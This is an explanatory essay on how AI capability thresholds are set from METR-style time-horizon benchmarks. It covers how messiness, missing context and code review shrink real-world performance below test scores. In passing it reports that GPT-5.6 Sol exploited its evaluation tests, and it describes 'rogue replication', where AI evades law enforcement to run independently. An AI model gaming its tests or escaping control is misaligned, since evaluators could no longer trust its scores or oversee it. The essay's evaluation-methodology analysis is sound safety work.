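# Adjusting AI capability thresholds when tests are cleaner than real work

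## What capability thresholds and time horizons are

A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards on a model or restricts its release. Thresholds cover abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Evaluators can rarely test the harmful act, so they give the model stand-in tasks that are safe to run, come with full instructions and have answers a computer can mark. When a model passes, someone still has to decide whether it could do the real task, which is usually longer, less clearly specified and leaves less room for mistakes.

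Several AI companies faced that decision over biology in 2025. Their tests before release could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence begun by the governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies were worried about uplift, which is how much more people can achieve with an AI system than without it. They added the safeguards because they could not show that the uplift was small, even though they had not shown that it was large.

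Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a capability threshold for AI research, set at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its own AI development, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI). In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then spent 11 weeks with the company's internal data. It estimated that by October capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a comment from METR researcher Ajeya Cotra, who read the findings as showing that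 the threshold "has already been crossed".

The estimate, though, covers well-defined tasks. Infobae reported in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) that METR cautioned that its index measures work that is easy to check and so might exaggerate the real improvement. METR also said the figure might be too low, because automating more of the research could speed things up further. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

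### From a pathway to timed tasks

A threshold needs tests, and evaluators design them by starting from a pathway, which is a sequence of steps by which a person or an AI system could cause a given serious harm. They pick out steps where AI could replace or assist skilled labour and write a self-contained task for each. In runaway AI research, for example, one step is making experiments run faster. In a matching test task, the model gets a script that fine-tunes a language model and has to cut the running time without changing what the script does. The evaluators then time skilled people on the same task and use that time as its difficulty rating.

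Measuring tasks by how long they take people puts a nine-minute repair and an eight-hour research problem on the same scale. It does not guarantee transfer, which is the degree to which success on test tasks carries over to the real work they represent.

The best-known scale of this kind comes from METR. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks from three collections:

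- 66 single-step tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds, such as choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password
- 97 tasks from HCAST, a set of problems in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take from one minute to thirty hours
- 7 tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems rated at eight hours each

A program scores every task. METR hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, and its own staff did the very short tasks. Together they made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, the time rating is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, but for 21 HCAST tasks METR used researchers' estimates. On RE-Bench, people instead had eight hours to score as high as they could, and a model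 passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours.

These ratings can err in both directions. Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and leaving out the failures probably makes the long tasks look shorter than they are. But the contractors were also new to each task, which can make tasks look longer. When METR gave outside contractors real issues from one of its own code repositories, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours for a new hire or a freelancer. A threshold stated in hours is hard to interpret unless it also specifies who would be doing the work.

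### The time horizon and its formula

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When an agent (a model with tools that let it act over many steps) completes a task, it is usually several times faster than a person, so neither horizon measures how long the AI spends working.

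To find the horizon, Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve:

success probability = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task and h is the model's 50% horizon. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. If the task is exactly as long as the horizon, the bracket equals zero and the probability is one half. *How to game the METR plot* describes the remaining term, β, as the slope. The larger β is, the faster success falls as tasks get longer. The fit estimates h and β for each model from its own results. With natural logarithms, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, which is easier to use by hand.

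Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so this model's 80% horizon would be 3.2 hours. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so 5 to the power β must equal 4, and β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. For a four-hour task, h/t is 4. The odds are 4 to the power 0.86, about 3.3 to 1, and the chance of success is about 77%. The same curve gives other lengths:

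| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 4 hours | 77% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 31% |

The ratio of one fifth is approximate. Kwa and colleagues give a range of one sixth to one quarter, which puts the four-hour answer between about 75% and 80%, a small error compared with the others.

METR warns that time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the task suite used for its published chart. This is so even though METR (2026) had expanded the suite to 228 tasks and increased the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reported an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change the result to something like 8 or 20 hours. If a model solves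 nearly every task in the suite, the fit can't place an upper bound on its time horizon.

A success rate of 77% is an average across a collection of tasks. The model's chance on the one task that matters on a pathway might be close to 0 or close to 1. For example, GPT-5 has a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

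The 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. In notes on the method's limits published by METR, one of the paper's main authors points out that a curve with only two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on hard tasks can pull the 80% horizon down. He also thinks that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with almost none of them faulty. The formula gives the 16-hour model a 99% horizon of under five minutes, but that number is too unreliable to base a rule on.

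The curve describes test tasks. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, it predicts about 81% success on a three-hour task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* puts its agents' success rate at 46% on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. The agents and the methods of timing differ, so the size of the gap is not yet a meaningful measurement.

### Messiness and two errors that resemble it

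Messiness means the features of real work that tests tend to leave out, such as unclear goals, missing context, slow feedback, irreversible mistakes, and other people's reactions. One METR task, which takes a person about 56 minutes, is to write a script that converts data from one format to another. The model works out the conversion rules from example files, and a program checks the output.

The same job would be harder at a company that is merging two customer databases. Nobody has written the rules down, and the sales and billing departments disagree about what counts as one customer. Staff keep editing the records during the conversion. A wrong merge overwrites the original, and the first sign of trouble may be a complaint three weeks later. The programming is much the same in both versions, and most of the added difficulty is in finding out what the job is and doing it without breaking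 anything.

Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks differ from real work in these ways. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, set few limits on resources, penalize single mistakes lightly, and take place in environments that mostly stay the same unless the model changes them. They rated their longer tasks on 16 messiness factors and found that models did worse on the messier ones, even after accounting for task length.

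Critics draw much stronger conclusions. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are so contrived that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace workers or endanger anyone. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from the benchmark with task records from inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that the real horizons are more than thirty times shorter at 80% success. Naam's case is more useful to someone setting a threshold because it gives a number to examine. Witkin is right that the tasks are artificial, but an artificial test can still be informative if someone measures how well its results transfer to real work.

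A messiness discount lowers a test result to estimate performance on real, messy work. It makes sense only if messiness explains the gap between the test result and real performance, and other faults in a test can cause a similar gap.

Weak prompting or tooling is one. A model may fail because the evaluators gave it a poor set of tools or cut it off too early, and a determined user could then get more out of it than the test did. METR tries to prevent this by tuning its setup on a separate small group of tasks, fixing spurious failures, and checking whether the model had enough room to work. This fault makes the score too low, while messiness makes it too high as a guide to real work. Applying a messiness discount to a badly run test therefore lowers a number that was already too low. The remedy is to run the test again properly. (Cheating pushes the other way: when METR (2026) evaluated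 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the measured horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators counted runs in which the model had exploited the test.)

A test can also cover the wrong field. In follow-up work, METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but those for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Clearer instructions would not close that gap. Someone worried about laboratory work learns little from a software horizon, discounted or not, without evidence linking the two.

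### Two ways to be wrong and three proposed remedies

Whoever applies a threshold can make two mistakes. A false alarm is treating a model as past the threshold when it cannot do the dangerous thing. The developer may then withhold a useful product or turn away biologists and security researchers doing legitimate work. A missed danger is treating a model as below the threshold when it can do the dangerous thing, so the developer releases it without the safeguards it needs. Bengio and colleagues describe a wider version of this choice as an "evidence dilemma," in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

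Discounting the score takes the least work of the three proposed remedies, but it reduces the risk of overestimating a model's ability by increasing the risk of underestimating it. A model with a measured horizon of 16 hours is well above an eight-hour threshold, but dividing by three puts it below, at a little over five hours. The decision then depends on whether three is the right factor, and on whether a factor estimated from ordinary office or software work holds for someone trying to do harm.

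Evaluators can instead build messier tests and rely less on the discount. METR tried this in November 2026 by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Models remained weaker on the tasks that call for judgement than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Such long, open-ended tasks are expensive to calibrate. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on one 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more, assuming an experienced programmer could take a month away from other work.

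The third remedy is a field trial, a study that measures outcomes when people or AI agents do real work or a close physical stand-in for it. A trial can measure uplift directly by comparing people who have the AI system with people who do not. But recruiting participants and letting them finish takes time, and by then the developer may have a newer model to evaluate.

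## Comparing test tasks with the hazardous work they stand for

Anyone who wants to discount a test score because real work is messier first has to describe what the test left out. One model may fail because nobody told it what counts as success, and another because a single mistake ended the attempt. How much each problem matters differs between a break-in and laboratory work. Kwa and colleagues provide a checklist of 16 yes-or-no factors, which they wrote to compare their own test tasks with real work.

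### METR's 16 messiness factors

Thirteen of the factors fit into seven groups:

| Kind of difficulty | Factors that count towards it |
|---|---|
| Unclear goals | The instructions leave out something about scoring that affects what the agent should do. The output has to meet unstated requirements to be useful. A person does at least some of the scoring. |
| Missing information | The agent has to find out things it could not know in advance. An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty. |
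| Limited resources | Success depends on careful use of something the agent cannot replace, such as a fixed number of guesses. |
| Irreversible errors | The agent cannot easily get back to the starting state. A fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making a permanent, costly mistake in the first half of the work. |
| Changing environments | Conditions that affect success change even if the agent does nothing. |
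| Other agents | An opponent exploits weak play. The agent has to coordinate in real time with other agents or services, or run several processes at once. |
| Weak feedback | The task gives the agent no way to check its answer. The agent cannot easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect. |

The remaining three are whether the task comes from real work without simplification, whether the agent has to modify itself or build its own tools, and whether it has to make itself better at a wide range of tasks.

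A task can leave important requirements unstated. For example, a task to train a good small language model might set a target only for accuracy, but a model that met the target would be useless if it took a minute to produce each token. Causes can also be unclear. Suppose an agent is tuning a computer cluster that occasionally slows down for reasons unrelated to the agent's changes. If the cluster slows down just after the agent changes a setting, the agent can't easily tell whether the change was the cause.

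Two contractors and a researcher at METR marked which of 16 messiness factors were present in each HCAST and RE-Bench task. A task's messiness score is the number of factors present.

The factors cover all five ways in which Kwa and colleagues say their tasks differ from real work, such as automatic scoring and mild penalties for mistakes. Some of these differences result from how people build tests. A program can mark only certain kinds of answer, which leaves less room for judgement about what makes an answer good. METR avoided tasks that a single mistake could ruin, partly because measuring how long people take to do them would cost more. The differences also occur together, since a mistake does more damage when an opponent can exploit it, as in chess.

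The checklist omits some gaps between the test tasks and real work. None of the tasks needs a mouse, and few demand the very high reliability that some real jobs do. METR also made sure that a person had completed every task at least once. Someone attempting a harmful project can't be sure that it is possible with their instructions and tools.

### Messiness scores and the messier half

The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, so this ordinary piece of professional work falls outside the range of their data.

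According to the paper's description of its chart, each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower on tasks of the same length, for models released up to early 2025. A model that succeeded on 60% of tasks of a certain length would succeed on about 36% of equally long tasks with three more messiness factors. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that task length didn't explain.

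Transcripts of failed attempts suggest some reasons. Models often could not tell whether an answer was right unless they had a test to run. They also guessed when they could have looked something up. In one task, the instructions included the location of the documentation for an unfamiliar interface, but agents typically opened it only after a guess had produced an error.

Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a messier half and a tidier half. By Witkin's reading of their chart, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. He argues that this chart should have been the paper's headline, because METR presents its messiness factors as features of hard real-world tasks. He adds that the benchmark would then have had much less impact.

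Witkin also objects to faults unrelated to messiness. About a third of the tasks in the full HCAST collection have public solutions, which models may have seen in training. METR recruited the people it timed mainly through its employees' professional network, and he estimates that it collected about three timings per task.

The 30% figure is hard to use because it mixes messiness with length. Messier tasks tend to be longer, so models would probably do worse on the messier half even if messiness made no difference. Kwa and colleagues report that success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025, so success on the shorter messy tasks must have reached at least 40%. The estimate of 8 points per factor is more useful for setting a threshold because it compares tasks of equal length.

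The paper mainly defends the trend. If METR's tasks are too easy or too hard for their length, the error moves every model's time horizon in the same direction, so the paper treats the rate of growth as more reliable than any single horizon. Forecasts also depend more on that rate than on the starting horizon. For example, if OpenAI's o1 has a horizon of 39 minutes and horizons double every 218 days, models reach a one-month horizon 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years, but doubling the doubling time would add another 4.8. In notes that METR (2026) published, one of the paper's main authors says that the slope mattered more than any particular model's exact horizon. A reader commenting on Witkin's article in Transformer also defends the graph, saying that it clearly contains some signal, and asks critics to predict how far it will generalize.

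Witkin's complaint has more force against a threshold than against a forecast, because a threshold depends on a model's level of capability. If a model's real horizon is a quarter of the measured one, it may not have reached the threshold yet, but the delay may be short. A fourfold gap is two doublings, which would take 14 months at the seven-month doubling time in the original paper and eight months at the faster four-month rate that METR has also used. This assumes that models improve as fast on messy work as on tidy work. Kwa and colleagues found similar improvement on the messier and tidier halves of a task set, but no task in it scored above 8 for messiness, so the finding is only weak evidence about work that would score 12.

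### Missing context and "expert hours"

Context is what experienced employees know that isn't in the instructions and that most outside experts don't know. Someone who maintains a piece of software may guess the cause of a bug from earlier bugs, and knows whether the organisation wants a quick patch or a thorough repair. The METR notes list low context separately from messiness. It needs separate treatment because it affects how long people take on a task as well as the AI's chances of success.

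The best evidence on it is METR's comparison of contractors with the maintainers of its own code, and that comparison is small. Kwa and colleagues took five real issues, split one of them in two, and asked maintainers to grade the solutions by hand as if they were reviewing a colleague's work. They got times from both groups for only four pieces of work:

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
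|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| 8 | 20 min | 113 min | about 5.5 | 93 min |
| 9, second part | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| 11 | 5 min | 93 min | 18.6 | 88 min |

(The contractor's solution to issue 8 still needed changes before METR could use it, and the contractor on issue 9 worked on a slightly different version.)

Three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, did about as well as the contractor times predicted but worse than the maintainer times predicted. Issue 11, which meant writing simple comments in ten files, takes a maintainer five minutes, but the models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts. They struggled for somewhat different reasons than the contractors, who often didn't know the tools that the code used. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the larger context of a real codebase.

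The difference between test tasks and real work matters when someone states a threshold in terms of how many hours a task takes an expert. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025, METR projected that over the following six months OpenAI's agents would probably still fail at least half the time on tasks that take an expert software engineer more than 20 hours. METR judged this level of capability too low to pose a catastrophic risk through automated AI research or "rogue replication", in which AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans.

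Suppose a regulator turned that into a threshold of 20 expert hours. If the ratios above held for long tasks, a task that takes a contractor 20 hours would take a maintainer about one to four hours, while a task that takes a maintainer 20 hours would take a contractor 100 to 360 hours. Two people could therefore apply the same threshold to the same model and reach opposite decisions, depending on which group they counted as experts.

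The ratios probably don't hold for long tasks. In the last column, contractors needed roughly 60 to 90 extra minutes whether the maintainer took five minutes or 20. That looks more like a fixed amount of time spent learning the code than a multiplier, and an extra hour and a half hardly matters in a 20-hour job.

A second small check supports the same conclusion. Kwa and colleagues timed contractors on six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software fixes with time estimates for an engineer who has spent a few hours learning the code. The contractors averaged about 33 minutes on four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes, but took two to three hours on two tasks estimated at one to four hours, which fits the estimate. People on long projects may have to keep learning new things, so the extra time is unlikely to stay fixed, but this is too little data to justify multiplying a month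 of work by 5 or 18.

Hours can also be a misleading measure of difficulty because they include waiting. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a test of agents on command-line work, agents passed 51% of tasks that needed five commands or fewer, even when the recording of a person doing the task ran past three minutes. They passed only 25% of tasks that needed more than 20 commands and took people under a minute. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on everyday computer work, 44% of the tasks that a skilled person could finish in under half an hour were still hard for agents, partly because reading and operating the screen is demanding.

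### Three kinds of hazardous work

The seven groups can be used to compare a test with a particular kind of hazardous work. The ratings below are rough judgements based on METR's definitions, not measurements. "High" means the work has a lot of that difficulty.

| Difficulty | Network intrusion | Laboratory biology | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear goals | Low: access works or it doesn't | Low when repeating a known result | High when choosing what to study, low when making code faster |
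| Missing information | High: the network is unfamiliar | High: written methods leave out practical skill | Mixed: the company's records are available, but nobody knows the result yet |
| Limited resources | Low for computing, high for chances to get in | High: materials and equipment | High for large training runs, low for small ones |
| Irreversible errors | High if anyone is watching | High: a spoiled sample can mean starting again | Mostly low: researchers can return to saved versions |
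| Changing environments | High in a defended network, low in a neglected one | High: living material changes on its own | Mostly low |
| Other agents | High: defenders react | Low at the bench | Mixed: colleagues and parallel experiments |
| Weak feedback | Low for gaining access, high for knowing whether anyone has noticed | High: results are slow and causes are hard to separate | Low for engineering, high for ideas that pay off only at large scale |

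Much of the messiness in an intrusion comes from the defenders, who change the environment and can end the attempt after a small mistake. An evaluator who tests a model only on undefended systems therefore leaves out several factors at once. METR reasoned similarly about rogue replication. It expected that an AI system trying to avoid law enforcement and fraud-prevention teams would need to be much more reliable, at much more complex operations, than the tests showed.

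Defenders matter much less in laboratory work, where the messiness is physical. Materials run out, experiments take time, and when an experiment fails, the worker may not know which step went wrong. A software test includes little of this. An evaluator can learn more by testing the model's advice to someone doing the work, though the result then also depends on that person.

AI research is closest to METR's test tasks, and some of it is the same kind of work. The messy parts are choosing a promising question and judging whether a result means anything. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also pointed to the time people spend checking the AI's work. METR set its danger level at a tenfold speedup of AI researchers. If reviewing and correcting code takes a person more than a tenth of the time it would have taken to write it, the speedup on that code stays below tenfold however fast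 the AI works. METR therefore expected a tenfold speedup to require almost complete automation of engineering with very little oversight.

Every column also contains steps as clean as a benchmark task. An intruder can study a private copy of a program unobserved and retry as often as they like. A biologist can repeat an analysis on a computer without using up any material. An AI researcher can time a training script before and after a change. A messiness discount has little to correct on such steps, and a person planning harm may be able to choose them.

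Ordinary test scores may even understate what models can do on very clean work. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR researcher, describes agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect but better than one would naively expect from the agents' measured time horizons. Because these projects were very well specified, they are evidence about the clean steps of a pathway but provide little evidence about the messy ones.

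### Common scoring mistakes

A score out of 16 can lead people to treat every factor as equally important. Unclear goals can add three points and limited resources only one, just because METR split unclear goals into more factors. Automated AI research can gain two points because the AI modifies and improves itself, even if the work is routine. In an intrusion, one alert defender may matter more than all the other factors combined.

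A factor that slows people down can even help the AI. Kwa and colleagues took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the file and folder names with meaningless ones, and stopped telling the agent which report to look in. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, found nothing because the report had a slightly different name, and guessed. When the question didn't name the report, o1 searched more widely.

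Extrapolating the estimate of 8 points per factor to very messy work is also risky. It would put success on a research paper 47 to 96 percentage points below success on an average METR task, but the data contain nothing that messy. Kwa and colleagues also chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of the time, and they warn that adjustments based on these factors may work less well for models released much later.

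An evaluator can easily adjust for context twice. Suppose a model has a horizon of 16 contractor hours. The evaluator divides by eight to convert this to the hours of someone who knows the system, which gives two hours. The evaluator then divides by three, because a company found that its agents' real horizon was a third of the test result, and gets 40 minutes. If the company timed its tasks by how long its own staff took, the factor of three already includes the staff's advantage in context, so dividing by eight as well makes the estimate far too low. For a network intrusion, dividing by eight may have been wrong anyway, since an intruder usually starts as an outsider too. On METR's internal issues, contractor time roughly explained the models' results without a further discount for messiness.

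People also score a whole pathway when only one step is the bottleneck. If a pathway has five steps with messiness scores of 2, 2, 3, 3 and 12, the average is 4.4, not far from that of METR's test tasks. But an AI system working alone still has to get through the step that scores 12. If it can't, treating the whole pathway as fairly clean produces a false alarm.

A group of people might already be able to do four messy steps, which score 9, 10, 11 and 12, but lack the skill for a fifth, clean step that scores 2. The group needs the AI only for the clean step, so heavily discounting the model's score on that step because the five steps average 8.8 could lead a developer to miss the danger. Before scoring anything, the evaluator should work out which steps people can already do and which they would need the AI for.

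## Measuring how far test scores overstate real work

To measure how much the difficulties left out of a test lower a model's success, rather than just list them, an evaluator has to judge the same work twice, once by the test's standard and once by the standard of the people who would use the result. METR has made this comparison twice, both times with software. OpenAI and Google have also published success rates for work that their own staff handed to AI agents. These rates are closer to real use but much harder to compare with test scores.

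### METR's two code reviews

The first attempt, METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on only 18 issues (requests for a fix or a new feature) from two large open-source projects. Each issue had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, with an average of 1.3 hours. The issues came from a trial in which AI tools had slowed experienced developers down, and METR wanted to know why a model with a time horizon of about an hour had not helped more.

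The agent worked alone and could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions. METR ran those tests on the agent's code. Its staff then read 15 of the finished changes and judged whether the project could accept them without substantial extra work.

The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 19 percentage points. None of the 15 changes was usable as submitted, including four that had passed the tests. One of those four got the main function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting faults. METR estimated that a person would need at least 15 minutes, and 26 on average, to repair a change that had passed. That average is about a third of the time a maintainer took to do the whole job, so the agent's draft still had some value.

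The 38% success rate is close to what METR's benchmark predicts. Assuming a typical slope for the time horizon curve, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds about 44% of the time on a 1.3-hour task. The agent therefore wrote working code about as often on a real project as on METR's benchmark, and most of the shortfall came from requirements that the tests did not check.

Fifteen changes are too few to establish how large that shortfall is. Even if 18% of the agent's changes were usable, a sample of 15 would contain none about one time in 20. METR's reviewers did not maintain either project, and METR calls the repair times very rough. Both projects are mature and set higher standards for documentation and style than many software jobs do. METR also used a basic agent and spent only a few hours improving its instructions, so a more determined user might have got better code from the same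 model.

In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, using project maintainers and changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The changes were for issues in SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from 12 projects and uses tests to score every solution. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to 95 of the issues, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The published counts imply that 265 of these changes had passed the tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so on only one of 27 issues.

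Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so a rejection might be bad luck for the agent. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model whose changes the maintainers accepted on 34% of issues would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this correction, acceptance ran 24.2 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. The counts allow a rough reconstruction of what that means:

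| | Share of all issues | Share of test-passing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 56% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 21% | 38% |
| Accepted, after the correction | 31% | 55% |

The bottom right figure corresponds to METR's headline finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

METR's error margins leave out the uncertainty in the correction. The sample has only 47 human-written changes, so the true acceptance rate for such work could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted gap between roughly 18 and 30 points. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old changes and approved them for that reason, which would raise the baseline and exaggerate the gap. On the other hand, METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, the one fault that all four passing changes had in the 2025 study.

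A more important limit is that the agents got only one attempt. A human developer whose change has problems usually receives comments and submits a new version, and projects had already accepted the human-written changes in the baseline. METR says it is not claiming the agents lack the ability to pass review, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the faults. The 24 points are therefore the gap between an agent's first submission and acceptable work. The gap would probably be smaller if a reviewer sent the code back with comments.

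The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes also varied widely in seriousness. Some changes were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem at all. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Anthropic models. Anyone basing a threshold on this study would have to specify which of these failures matter for the work in question, because poorly written code may still run.

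### Success rates inside OpenAI

The code reviews kept the tasks fixed and changed only the standard, whereas OpenAI's data covers whatever tasks its researchers gave their agents. In September 2026, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often the agents had succeeded between January and July, and grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have taken. Success generally rose in several time bands. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention, and the published chart excluded tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine.

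The November update counted only tasks that agents finished on their own. OpenAI estimated that their success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI changed its method between the earlier report and this update, so the two sets of figures don't form a single series.

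The rates also varied widely by type of work. OpenAI's summary gives three of the figures below. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists the rates for communication, analysis and research infrastructure. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), lists those for technical questions and for training and evaluation environments.

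| Kind of work, August to October 2026 | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

(Some of these categories are broader than others and may overlap.)

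Messiness alone does not predict this order. Agents did well at communication, even though a program can't easily grade it, and did worst at writing code, which is what most benchmarks test. One possible reason is that code for serving models is part of large, specialised systems that take a lot of context to understand. Another is that the classifier passed some kinds of work more easily than others. TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments could contain mistakes that took people substantial work to correct. If the classifier passed some of those, OpenAI's rates are too high in the same way that SWE-bench scores are.

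Because success rates vary so much between kinds of task, the overall rate depends heavily on what people delegate. Suppose agents do only monitoring, where they succeed 79% of the time, and serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. Raising monitoring from 30% to 70% of the tasks would raise their overall success rate from 41% to 63% without any improvement in the model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise since March.

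The rates could instead understate how much the models had improved, if tasks within a time band were getting harder. OpenAI said in its September report that researchers were handing over more high-level and longer tasks as the year went on. At any given moment, though, researchers probably keep back the work they expect an agent to fail at, so the success rate is higher on delegated tasks than it would be on all of the company's research.

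### Naam's 33-fold and 41-fold gaps

According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Google DeepMind published a very similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, though for only one period. Naam converts both companies' data into time horizons at 80% success and gets about nine minutes for Google and 16 minutes for OpenAI. He adjusts the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faults in the agents' tools.

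Naam estimates the benchmark horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score of general capability that the research group Epoch AI publishes for each model. Among models that METR has tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five additional points on the index. Extending that rule to newer models gives horizons of about 8.8 hours for OpenAI's agents and 6.2 hours for Google's. These are 33 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes and 41 times as long as Google's nine.

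The 16-minute estimate holds up reasonably well. If the two bands in OpenAI's November report represent tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, a logistic curve through their success rates of 46% and 35% also gives an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The close match is partly luck, because this calculation uses unadjusted rates and extends the curve to tasks far shorter than any in either band. If the success rate in the longer band had been 32%, the same method would have given 28 minutes.

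The 50% horizon changes less, from 2.2 hours with the published rate to 2.3 hours with the changed one. The gap is also smaller, at 20 times compared with 33 times at 80%. METR's 80% horizons are about a fifth of its 50% horizons, so an 80% horizon of 8.8 hours corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 44 hours, against 2.2 hours in OpenAI's data.

Inaccurate time estimates could produce this difference. METR times people on most of its tasks, while OpenAI estimates how long a person would have needed. Suppose some tasks in the 15-minute group would really take three hours. Agents fail many of those, which lowers the group's success rate, while short tasks mislabelled as long raise the success rate in the longer groups. Both errors flatten the curve of success against task length. A flatter curve reaches 80% only at much shorter tasks, so random errors shorten the 80% horizon more than the 50%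 one. If the estimates are also too low on average, both horizons come out too short.

The choice of worker probably matters more. METR's ratings are for someone new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster, though he replies that his gaps are well above tenfold. But if OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, correcting for a tenfold difference in speed would reduce the gap to only about threefold.

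A tenfold correction is too large for long tasks if newcomers lose a fixed amount of time per job, and METR's contractors seemed to lose roughly 60 to 90 minutes. With that time added, a 16-minute task takes a newcomer 76 to 106 minutes, and the gap at 80% success falls from a factor of 33 to a factor of between five and seven. The extra time matters less at 50% success, because the task there was already more than two hours long.

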